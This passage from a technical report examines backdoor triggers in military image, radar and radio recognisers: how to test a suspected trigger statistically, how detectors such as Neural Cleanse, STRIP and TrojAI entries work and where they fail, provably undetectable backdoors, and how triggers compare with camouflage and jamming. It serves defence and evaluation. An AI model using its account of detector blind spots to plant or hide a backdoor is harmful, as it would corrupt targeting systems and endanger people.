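| 15,000 frames from 30 passes, treated as independent | 13,500 | 89.5% to 90.5% |

The last row is the 30-pass trial with 500 frames from each pass. Its interval is about 23 times too narrow.

If the clean model makes the same error on 3 of the 30 recordings, its interval is 3% to 26%. Under the rule suggested earlier, the owner would call the trigger confirmed, because 74% is above 50% and 26% is below 30%. The owner could call it refuted only if it succeeded at most once in 30, which gives an interval with an upper end of 17%. Two successes would raise the upper end to 21%.

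A trial in which every pass succeeds also needs a confidence interval, and the Wilson formula can provide one. For ten successes in ten passes, the lower limit of the 95% interval is 72%. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested evasion attacks on commercial systems, and every combination ended in all successes or all failures. The study argues that it cannot compute statistical significance because the results do not vary, and that such results confirm the hypothesis by themselves. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 independent experiments at each combination of distance and angle, and even 20 successes would give a lower limit of 84%. If the trigger in *CIS-BA* had worked in all six of its videos, the lower limit would be 61%.

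### No false activations in 300 passes

The owner also needs to know how often the suspect model gives the target label when the trigger is absent. Suppose this never happens in 300 independent passes. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of that result is $(1-q)^{300}$, which is 5% when $q$ is about 1%, so a true rate of 1% is still plausible.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit on its probability is $3/n$. A statistics page from the University of York uses a stricter convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%, so the limit after 300 event-free passes is 1.2%.

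A rate of 1% would account for all 100 unexplained errors a month in the earlier example of accidental activation. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 passes without an error. Archived recordings can supply most of these passes, provided that the model did not train on the recordings and the owner counts vehicles rather than images.

### How a trial misleads

| Fault | Effect on the result | How it shows in a report |
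|---|---|---|
| Training and testing at one site | The model may respond to the place or the camera, not the marking | One location, or a random split of a single collection |
| Picking good angles | The average covers only the easy directions | A narrow range of angles with no reason given, or gaps in the results |
| Dropping failed runs | The success rate rises | Totals that differ between tables, or a count of "valid" runs only |
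| Tuning after seeing results | Luck looks like skill | Several versions of the marking, and no new test of the final one |

*DoD Manual 5000.101* specifies independent test data that share no examples with the development data, include unfamiliar conditions, and stay hidden from the developers. Such data are a strong remedy for the limits of testing at one site, but the manual does not explicitly specify a second site, so an owner should add one.

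A team may have a legitimate reason to drop runs, such as a sensor failure, but the report should list them and give the success rate with them counted as failures. If a team made 40 passes, discarded 10 and reported 27 successes in the remaining 30, the cautious figure is 27 in 40, or 68%.

Tuning is harder to see and can make a useless marking appear to work. Suppose a team tries 20 useless markings, five passes each, on a model that makes the relevant error 10% of the time without any marking. There is an 82% chance that at least one marking will appear to work in two or more passes. A team that reports only that marking will claim a success rate of at least 40%. In fresh passes with the same marking, the rate would usually fall back to about 10%.

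### Official requirements and red-team exercises

According to the manual, live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems in the United States must include data poisoning and evasion, and operational test plans must account for malicious poisoning. The manual sets no sample sizes and gives no procedure for testing a trigger. The first step in the Department of Defense guidebook, before anyone evaluates the model, includes asking whether anyone has checked the data for poisoning. The Department of Defense (2025) later published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems in September 2025.

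SABER is the most relevant public exercise programme. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in a DARPA article that no well-developed capability exists to assess deployed battlefield AI for vulnerabilities. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, describes a plan for four months of preparation, then four exercises over nine months. The exercises are meant to establish baselines for attackers and defenders and to include repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes field tests of ground and air systems. No results appear to be public yet.

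### A checklist for reading a claim

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of physical attacks on machine learning, found that some papers described their real-world tests too poorly for anyone to evaluate or repeat them. Readers will therefore often find the questions below unanswered. They need an answer to the third to call the effect a backdoor, and to the fifth to put a usable uncertainty interval around a reported percentage.

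1. Which model, marking and wrong answer does the claim concern, and did the researchers fix the measure of success before testing?
2. Did a real sensor record a real marking, or did someone add it by computer?
3. How often did a clean model make the same error on the same recordings?
4. How often did an unrelated marking of the same size cause it?
5. How many independent passes, vehicles and copies of the marking were there?
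6. Did the test use a different site and different days from the training data?
7. Which angles, ranges, weather and times of day are missing?
8. Do the passes add up, with a reason for every one left out?
9. Did the researchers test the final marking on new passes after they stopped adjusting it?
10. How many passes without the trigger did they check for false activations?

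## Searching a model or dataset for a hidden trigger

A field trial can test a suspect marking, but an owner who bought a recogniser or trained one on outside data usually has no marking to test. The owner has to search for a trigger that may not exist. The choice of method depends mainly on what the owner has access to, such as the model or its training data.

| Method | What the owner needs | What it assumes |
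|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Neural Cleanse) | The model and some clean images | The trigger is small and looks much the same in every image |
| Clustering of activations | The model and its training data | Poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the model |
| Input perturbation (STRIP) | The running model and some clean images | The trigger overrides everything else in the image |
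| Pruning and retraining | The model and clean training images | The backdoor uses parts of the network that clean images do not |
| Provenance checks | Records of collection and handling | The scene was honest when the sensor recorded it |

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others published in 2019, treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. If a small panel makes a model call any vehicle a truck, some small change to an image must produce that label, while the other labels should need larger changes.

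For each label $t$ in turn, the tester takes clean images $x$ and searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The first term falls when the model gives the answer $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. The tester then compares the mask sizes $X_t$ of all the labels, using an anomaly index:

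$$A_t = \frac{|X_t - \text{median}(X)|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}\big(|X - \text{median}(X)|\big)}.$$

A label is suspect if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used the same statistic on radio signals and put the chance that such a value is an outlier at more than 95%.

Suppose a recogniser knows ten vehicle types. The masks for nine of them cover the equivalent of 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels, and the mask for "truck" covers 12. The index for "truck" is 5.9, so the tester flags it. If the trigger is a larger board and the smallest mask that works covers 50 pixels, the index is 1.97 and the model passes. The method can therefore miss large triggers, unless a small part of the board is enough to set off the backdoor.

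The statistic also fails when there are few labels. With two labels, both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67 and neither label can be flagged. Several of the radio attacks described earlier were tested on two-label classifiers.

A trigger that changes with the aspect angle violates the assumption that one pattern in one position fits every image. As the radar moves round a vehicle, a reflector appears in different places and may fade. A tester could search separately within narrow ranges of angle, but eight sectors and ten vehicle types would require 80 searches, each with fewer images. Reese and colleagues add that trigger reconstruction works less well when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger resembles ordinary data.

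Researchers at Indiana University, who took part in IARPA's TrojAI programme, studied how far a poisoned model's behaviour departs from a clean model's, because a larger departure is easier to detect. Their bounds on this departure grow with the share of inputs on which the trigger works. A trigger that tolerates small alterations, as physical triggers must, works on more inputs. Training a trigger to work from many angles may therefore make the backdoor easier to detect, even though the trigger becomes harder to reconstruct.

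Object detectors need a different search from classifiers because the tester must also choose which object to attack and which of many candidate boxes to change. According to Reese and colleagues, older methods such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours to scan one detector. ODSCAN, a method from Purdue University, takes a few hundred seconds. It picks a few likely pairs of true and false labels, places a polygon-shaped patch near the objects, and keeps refining the patch only for the most promising boxes. On 594 detectors, about half of them poisoned, ODSCAN's accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from classifiers.

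A sticker or a signboard fits the polygon assumption, but a blurred warm patch or a radar reflection may not. Success rate alone also could not distinguish reconstructions of real triggers from patches optimised against clean detectors, because the reconstructions often reached only 50% to 70% and the patches often exceeded 50%.

### Matching the reconstruction to a real object

A reconstructed pattern is usually a smudge of colour rather than an object someone could buy or build. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2021) added a step that converts the pattern into the name of an object. They poisoned 50 face-recognition networks, each with a different hat, mask, moustache, bow tie or pair of sunglasses as its trigger.

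Their search first reconstructs a pattern, with an extra penalty on edges so that it forms solid shapes. Software then compares the pattern with pictures of 50 accessories that are similar but not identical to the attacker's, and finds the position and size at which each one fits best. The tester then pastes each accessory onto clean faces at that position and ranks the accessories by how often the network gives the target label. The table shows how often an object of the right kind and colour ranked in the top five.

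| Test | Raj and colleagues | Reconstruction without the edge penalty | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, 50 candidates | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| One object, 151 candidates | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Two objects worn together | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The brute-force method pastes every candidate object at many positions and sizes. Its score fell much faster than the new method's when the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the list of candidates. The two-object row covers only ten networks, so 20% means two networks.

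This is the most useful of the reconstruction methods for a physical trigger, because five candidates are few enough to test in a field trial. But it can only find objects like those on the list. A military owner would have to compile a list of nets, tarpaulins, panels and stowed equipment, and would miss anything nobody had thought to include. The matching step changes an object's position and size but not its viewing angle. Raj and colleagues also pasted all their triggers digitally, so their figures don't measure losses through a real camera.

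The method is much worse at deciding whether a network has a backdoor. In a test on ten clean and ten poisoned networks with a threshold of 80%, it flagged 94% of the poisoned networks (presumably an average over several runs) and half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors. At these rates, if one recogniser in 100 were poisoned, fewer than 2% of the flagged recognisers would be poisoned.

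### Clustering the training data

An owner who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In activation clustering, the owner runs every training example through the trained model and records the values in its last hidden layer. Software uses these values to split the examples of each label into two groups, and the owner treats the smaller group as poisoned. If an attacker labelled marked tanks as trucks, the "truck" examples should divide into real trucks, which the model recognises by shape, and tanks, which it recognises by the mark.

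Images of a truck may also form separate clusters for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, such as whether they show its front or side, or were taken in Alabama or Florida. Images containing a natural physical trigger may not form their own cluster. In Wenger and colleagues' network, for example, faces with real accessories produced much the same activations as bare faces.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu got the best result for this idea on radio signals. When they had poisoned only a few recordings, the anomaly index, applied to activations, did not separate poisoned from clean recordings. They then used t-SNE, which plots each recording as a point on a plane so that similar recordings lie close together. With 80 poisoned recordings, a second classifier separated the poisoned points from the clean ones with more than 98% accuracy.

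That figure is weaker than it looks. They trained the second classifier on points they already knew to be clean or poisoned, information a real defender would not have. Their other figures imply about 800 clean recordings per label. If the test used that ratio, calling every recording clean would already give 91% accuracy. The result shows that the poisoning leaves a trace in the model, but a defender would still have to find it without knowing which points are poisoned.

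### Cleaning data from a few verified examples

A careful inspection may turn up a few confirmed poisons, and an October 2026 method makes use of them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. They train a separate network on other data to place similar images close together. Each unverified image $i$ then receives a score, which is an average of the verified labels weighted by similarity:

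$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much weight the closest matches get. The owner removes images that score 0.5 or more. With $\tau = 10$, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to the two verified poisons and 0.5 to the 20 verified clean images scores 0.85. If its similarity to the poisons is 0.7 instead, it scores 0.42 and stays in the training set.

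Han and colleagues tested the method on four backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 1% of 50,000 small photographs and left their labels correct.

| Attack | Success, no defence | After activation clustering | After SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.2% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 93.8% | 34.0% |

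Activation clustering did nothing against three of the four attacks. It worked against the fourth, but clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. SAGE weakened every attack and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, but a backdoor that still works 46% of the time is dangerous. FLARE reduced attack success to 5–10%, but the resulting models were right only about half the time.

The balance of the verified set mattered more than its size. In tests on attacks without a trigger, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the verified set had equal numbers from every class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues drew it at random. For vehicles, the owner should probably balance it by aspect angle too. If a reflector looks different from the side and both confirmed poisons show it from the front, a side view may fall below the threshold, like the image with a similarity of 0.7. A radar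 user would also need a feature network trained on radar images, since the one in the experiments was trained on ordinary photographs.

Confirming even two poisoned images is hard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had slight alterations and correct labels. A physical object recorded in an image is easier to spot than such alterations if the inspector knows it does not belong there.

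### Testing inputs and repairing the model

STRIP tests each image as it arrives. The system blends the image with $N$ clean images, one at a time, and runs each blend through the model. An ordinary tank mixed with a truck, then with a bulldozer, should give uncertain answers. If a trigger is present, the model should keep giving the target label with confidence. The system measures the uncertainty as the average entropy over the blends,

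$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{ni}\log_2 p_{ni},$$

where $p_{ni}$ is the probability the model gives to label $i$ on blend $n$. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, while 99% confidence in one of ten labels has about 0.1. The system rejects images with unusually low entropy.

Blending two images in equal parts halves the trigger's contrast. The thermal marking that stood out by 43 grey levels in the earlier example would stand out by about 21. That may be too little to activate the backdoor, in which case STRIP would let the original image through. A trigger that works only on tanks may also fail when a truck is blended over the tank. And if a backdoored detector has already dropped a vehicle from its output, STRIP has no prediction to test for that vehicle.

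Fine-Pruning repairs a model by running clean images through it, removing the units that stay almost inactive, and retraining the rest on clean data. This works if the backdoor uses its own units. But a trigger such as a warm panel or metal corner resembles features the recogniser already uses, so the same units may respond to both, and removing them would damage normal recognition.

Pruning too many weights can badly damage a clean model. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after simple pruning, and accuracy fell to 71% on poisoned models and 51% on clean ones. PSMA, a method from the research institute SRI, compares the network's internal values on each new image with its values on 300 reference images, and a second network corrects the values for the new image. With PSMA, attacks succeeded 7% of the time and accuracy stayed at 96% or above.

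SRI trained PSMA on 288 classifiers, half of them poisoned, a collection few model owners could assemble. In another test, taking the reference images from a different source raised attack success from 18% to 29%. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal of a backdoor remains unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

### Records of where the data came from

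Provenance checks do not depend on what the trigger looks like. An owner can record who collected each image, with which sensor and when, compare the number of images per class with the collection log, and store a digital fingerprint of every file so that later changes can be detected. For a downloaded model, the owner can check that the file matches the one its publisher released.

These checks work well against digital insertion. They matter most for data from the web, where an attacker may not need access to the owner's systems. Han and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could have controlled 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a public set of 400 million, by buying expired web domains.

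A physical trigger can pass all of these provenance checks. If someone fixed a panel to a vehicle before the collection flight, the image file is still authentic and its fingerprint still matches. An opponent's radio that marks its own transmissions also leaves no trace in the records. The records help mainly after an incident, when the owner needs to know which other images came from the same flight, site or contractor.

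### Defences for radar and radio

Ordinary defences often assume images with smooth textures and little noise, but radar images are noisy and lack smooth textures. In *DACO-BD*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2024) defend SAR classifiers by using a genetic algorithm to choose a combination of data augmentations, which are random changes such as flips and crops. The search minimises a weighted sum of the loss in accuracy and the attack success rate. They report satisfactory results against five kinds of attack on a ship dataset, a land-use dataset and MSTAR, and better results than four existing defences.

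The search needs triggered images to compute an attack success rate. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to tune the augmentations against other attacks and hope that the result carries over. It is less likely to carry over to physical triggers, because an attacker who wants a trigger to work from many angles will already have trained the model on it in varied positions and sizes. In the camera experiments by Li and colleagues, that kind of training made a trigger survive flips and shrinking.

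Hou and colleagues designed a defence for organisations that train a shared model by federated learning. In each round, the server uses a wavelet transform to split every participant's update into coarse and fine components, and marks the components where participants differ most. It then sends out training images with added speckle and a disturbance guided by those marks, which should teach the model to ignore such patterns. Finally, it gives less weight to participants whose updates or predictions change abruptly between rounds.

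The trigger was a bright three-by-three-pixel square, added to stored images to resemble a strong reflector. With 30% of the attackers' local images poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time on MSTAR without a defence, 22.9% with the best competing defence and 8.9% with the new one. Comparing the participants' updates contributed most to the new defence's effect. In the hardest version of one test, leaving that step out raised attack success from 9.3% to 25.3%.

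These are the strongest published figures for radar, but the formula for the disturbed training images includes the trigger pattern, and Hou and colleagues do not explain how the server would obtain it. The method also needs honest participants to compare against, so it cannot help an owner who trains alone on one poisoned dataset.

For radio classifiers, Salmi and Bogucka list augmentation, activation clustering, Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning as current defences. They report that several defences failed against their amplifier-distortion trigger. These failures are plausible because extra clipping leaves no small patch to reconstruct, and the classifier probably has no separate units that respond to the extra clipping when clean signals are clipped too. Nobody has tested the same defences on the trigger after a real transmission.

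### What TrojAI found

TrojAI, which began in 2020, is the largest test of methods for finding backdoors in trained models. Research teams received sets of clean and poisoned models to learn from, then submitted software that the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. The scores below are for trigger reconstruction and show the probability that the software rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

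| Round | Best score |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 |

Results varied greatly between teams. In February 2021, one scored 0.61 on the same models for which another scored 0.93.

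The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters and needs no images. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had many reference models, but its performance fell as models grew. An owner of a small radar classifier could train a few hundred reference models of the same design, some with planted triggers, but the detection software would learn to recognize only the kinds of trigger the owner had planted. For an owner with just one model, a more promising TrojAI method trains several student networks to copy it and measures how much they differ from it. This can reveal an ordinary backdoor, which tends not to pass to the students.

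Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but not simple. Detection software often fitted one round's models too closely and was sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the length of training. Methods for one type of data needed substantial work to suit another. Software that combined several teams' methods outperformed any single team's. They recommend that organisations combine several safeguards, including careful sourcing, input filters and monitoring after deployment.

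TrojAI's scores also come mostly from backdoors that work nearly every time. On 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, detection software that had scored a perfect 1.00 did worse, in one case little better than guessing. But in a round on question-answering models, weaker triggers typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. Physical triggers often work less reliably than digital ones, so TrojAI's best figures may not apply to them.

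### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and others, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. Its two main results hold under different conditions.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from a tester who can run the model but not look inside it by adding a digital signature check, the method used to verify that a software update is genuine. If certain values in the input form a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Without the secret key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. This method works for any model.

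In the other result, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. This result covers a narrower group of methods, those that train a simple model on randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Both results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

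Neither result describes a trigger painted on a panel. A signature is an exact string of numbers, often 512 bits long. If a camera reproduced each bit correctly 99% of the time, the whole signature would be correct in about 0.6% of images. Error correction of the kind used in QR codes would help, but the marking would still have to be large and sharp enough to read, which soon becomes impossible as distance increases. The signature backdoor is therefore mainly a danger where an attacker can edit the input file or, perhaps, transmit an exact waveform to a nearby receiver.

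Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, sets a further limit on what the proof covers. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Let $S$ be those labelled examples, $\text{Train}(S)$ the resulting model, and $B$ a check for whether the backdoor fires on an input $x$. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

is a rule that recognises the trigger, and ordinary training has learned it from the examples. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's poisoning fails as well. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this. When the secret was simple, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

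The argument applies to a marked tank labelled as a truck, but not to training images that an attacker has optimised pixel by pixel or to a model whose weights the supplier has edited. It also covers only reconstructing a trigger, not discovering that one exists. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, which would be 137 at a 5% poisoning rate on MSTAR, and probably has none before the first incident.

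The proof concerns only detection, so an owner still has several options. Reese and colleagues read it as evidence for repairing models without first deciding whether they are poisoned, for instance by routinely retraining every outside model. An owner can also train the recogniser in-house, with its own random numbers, to remove the attacker's opportunity. If a supplier has to do the training, the owner can choose the random seed, require the code and data, and repeat the run. If the software gives identical results each time, any difference in the weights would show that the supplier did not train the model as specified.

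## Comparing triggers with decoys, camouflage and jamming

An armed force can counter an opponent's recogniser without poisoning it, by painting its vehicles, building decoys, putting an evasion patch on a tank or jamming the radio links that the opponent's drones depend on. None of these methods requires access to training data, so a backdoor trigger is worthwhile only if it does something they cannot. The war in Ukraine provides the best public evidence about these other methods, but most of that evidence shows what each side has tried, not how well it worked.

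### Striped trucks, dummy soldiers and jammers

Pictures of Russian military trucks painted in black-and-white stripes appeared in June 2026. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with US-made Hornet drones, whose software may flag targets for an operator to choose from. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck unlike the images used to train the recogniser. If so, the paint is a crude evasion attack rather than a backdoor trigger, since it needs no poisoned model. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy pointed out that developers want military recognisers to be narrow, so that one trained on military buses does not also report school buses. This probably makes them easier to fool with unfamiliar paint.

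Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. The drone's owner would have to retrain the recognition model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and a truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) adds that the paint makes trucks more conspicuous to human pilots and does nothing against thermal cameras.

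Nobody seems to have published how often the stripes defeat a drone, and such effects are hard to measure even after use. Fast Company cites a 1918 British Admiralty analysis of ships painted in similar patterns. Submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ones on 1.12%, but 43% of the painted ships that were torpedoed sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones.

Decoys have a longer record in this war. By August 2023, the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the army, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen*. Ukraine's air force commander at the time said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot launchers and dummy aircraft. In autumn 2026, Russian troops set up fake firing positions with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied territory,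 probably to distract drones that find targets by themselves. There is no reliable data on whether this works, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*.

Decoys' cost advantage is clearest in the air. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks by a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, describes unarmed Russian drones that cost under $10,000 each and reportedly make up half of some swarms. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which returns a strong radar echo that makes the drone resemble an armed one. A Western interceptor costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. The comparison is less favourable on the ground, where an inflatable armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000 and a small attack drone costs about $400 before its sensor and explosives. Even the cheapest inflatable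 would have to attract 25 drones to pay for itself, unless it also saves a real vehicle.

The same veteran writes that no one has observed the effect of decoys on automated classifiers, which remains a hypothesis. A new decoy may fool a recogniser at first, but not after the recogniser is retrained on confirmed fakes.

Jamming attacks a drone's communications rather than its recogniser. In September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps used direction finders and jammers in the Operation Vivaldi offensive. The corps's deputy commander says that these and strict information silence helped to disrupt and suppress about 20,000 Russian drones. The figure is the corps's own, but it is far larger than anything researchers have shown for an attack on a recogniser. Jamming is less effective against drones that need no communications link, and Russian military bloggers describe the newer Hornet-2 as resistant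 to it. Fooling the recogniser becomes more valuable as more drones find targets on their own.

| Means | Access needed beforehand | Reliability | Secrecy | After discovery | Choice of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | Training data, labels or the model | Unmeasured on military systems | Can look ordinary and has no effect until used | Owner retrains; a new trigger needs new access | Whatever carries the trigger, with a chosen wrong answer |
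| Evasion patch | None, though a copy of the model helps | Varies with the model, distance and angle | Visible, and often odd-looking | Owner retrains; attacker computes a new pattern | Whatever carries the patch, but the wrong answer is harder to choose |
| Unusual paint | None | Unmeasured for the striped trucks | Obvious to people | Owner retrains; attacker repaints | Whatever carries the paint, with no control over the answer |
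| Decoy | None | Can fool people as well as software | Depends on a convincing copy | Builder changes the design | Attracts attention to itself and protects others indirectly |
| Jamming | None, but the jammer must cover the right frequencies | High against remotely controlled drones, low against autonomous ones | Gives away the jammer's position | Opponent changes frequency or guidance | Everything in range that uses the link |

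### When a trigger would be worth the trouble

The last column shows the trigger's main advantage. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law on anti-AI countermeasures in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Kwik (2024) notes that more specific errors are harder to cause. Making a recogniser less accurate is fairly easy, but making it ignore one side's soldiers and also fire on its owner's troops would probably take a backdoor, because without a special trigger the owner would soon notice its weapons attacking each other. Kwik adds that an armed force is likely to run many weapons on the same base model, so one backdoor could affect a whole fleet. However, the owner could also repair every weapon with one update.

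A trigger can also stay unused until it matters most, but this advantage may not be worth much for ordinary protection. Suppose the invented trigger from the field estimate works in 34% of encounters and unusual paint works in 20%, until the opponent retrains after 50 encounters. The trigger then saves 17 vehicles on average and the paint saves 10. But the paint's user can repaint twice and save 30 in total, while the trigger's user needs to get into the training data again.

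A trigger's usefulness also depends on the task. Hiding a convoy of ten vehicles requires the recogniser to miss all of them. The invented 34% combines a 70% chance that the backdoor survives in the deployed model with a 48.6% chance that the trigger then works on any one vehicle. The backdoor either survives for the whole convoy or for none of it, so if the results for each vehicle are otherwise independent, the chance of hiding all ten is $0.7 \times 0.486^{10}$, or about 1 in 2,000, and the chance of hiding at least one is about 70%. The chance of hiding all ten is higher if the triggers tend to succeed or fail together. A trigger is therefore better suited to an operation in which one wrong answer is enough, such as drawing a single strike to the wrong place.

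Someone who can alter the training data may also be able to copy the data or the model, and then design an evasion patch without changing anything the owner could find. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the US think tank RAND, measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier of small photographs to 73% accuracy and attacked it by changing the image files. An attacker who knew every parameter cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither the design nor the training data cut it to 18%, a difference of only ten points. However, the attacks were digital, and Zhang and colleagues say an opponent is unlikely to be able to add such noise to a remote sensor.

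Once a trigger is discovered, an owner who has the marking can photograph it and retrain on correctly labelled examples, as with the striped trucks. This would not remove other triggers the same attacker may have planted. Retraining on battlefield footage also needs care, because the opponent controls how its vehicles look. If most of the confirmed decoys in the footage share a paint scheme, the model may learn to associate the paint with decoys and dismiss real vehicles that carry it.

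### Who takes the threat seriously, and who doubts it

US agencies have funded work on the problem through TrojAI and SABER. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* lists attacks on AI among the "realistic threats" to Defense Department systems. DARPA's description of SABER, in the copy posted as Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), refers more cautiously to the "theoretical risks" of poisoning.

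Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the most direct case for poisoning in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on Articles of War, a blog run at West Point. He wants the United States to poison opponents' recognisers covertly in peacetime, and calls a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions the "ultimate goal". He also thinks the United States is exposed to the same attack because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. Kwik gives the example of the Pentagon using gig workers to label data for a drone project.

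Others worry about how long the damage could last. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoning mostly happens before a war, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply, and that poisoned data can be very hard to remove from a model. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), covers the national security risks. The INSS summary lists targeting among the systems at risk and warns that a manipulation can stay inactive until a crisis or a specific trigger.

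Zhang and colleagues, the best-known sceptics, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. In their view, the attacker needs to know a great deal about the system, many of the proposed routes are impractical, and cheaper methods often work better. Comparing data from several sensors reduces the risk further, and once the owner detects an attack, updating the model against that example is often trivial. They add that an opponent who has broken into the network could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, if the attacker has access.

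The two groups mostly discuss different attacks, so they disagree less than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues studied evasion and left out poisoning. Their point about knowledge applies less to a backdoor, because the attacker chooses the trigger and does not need to work out the model's weaknesses, but their points about access and cheaper alternatives apply more strongly. Conti concedes that the route most likely to succeed, a compromised engineer on the other side, is also the most difficult and the riskiest. Conti, White and the INSS summary give no figures on how often a planted trigger would work.

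The sceptics have the better argument about routine use, because paint and decoys are available now, while a trigger takes years to prepare and may not work. Concern about triggers is better founded for a force that downloads its models or outsources its labelling, because an attacker may then not need a spy.

### No documented use of a trigger

None of these battlefield reports, legal articles and policy studies describes a physical backdoor trigger used against a military system. The striped trucks look most like one, but the experts quoted explain the stripes without invoking data poisoning. Inside Telecom's *US Military Employs Data Poisoning as New AI Weapon* claims that the US military is "now deploying" data poisoning. Its opening paragraphs name no incident and closely follow Conti's proposal, including the drones that misidentify American vehicles and the comparison with Cold War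 espionage. Conti was recommending a policy rather than reporting an operation, so the article is not evidence of use.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an attacker would have good reason to keep quiet and the victim might blame the errors on a poor model. A dedicated search of incident reports might find one. Without a public precedent, anyone who claims to have found the first case should provide unusually good evidence, including a comparison with a clean model.

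### A tank that the model calls an ambulance

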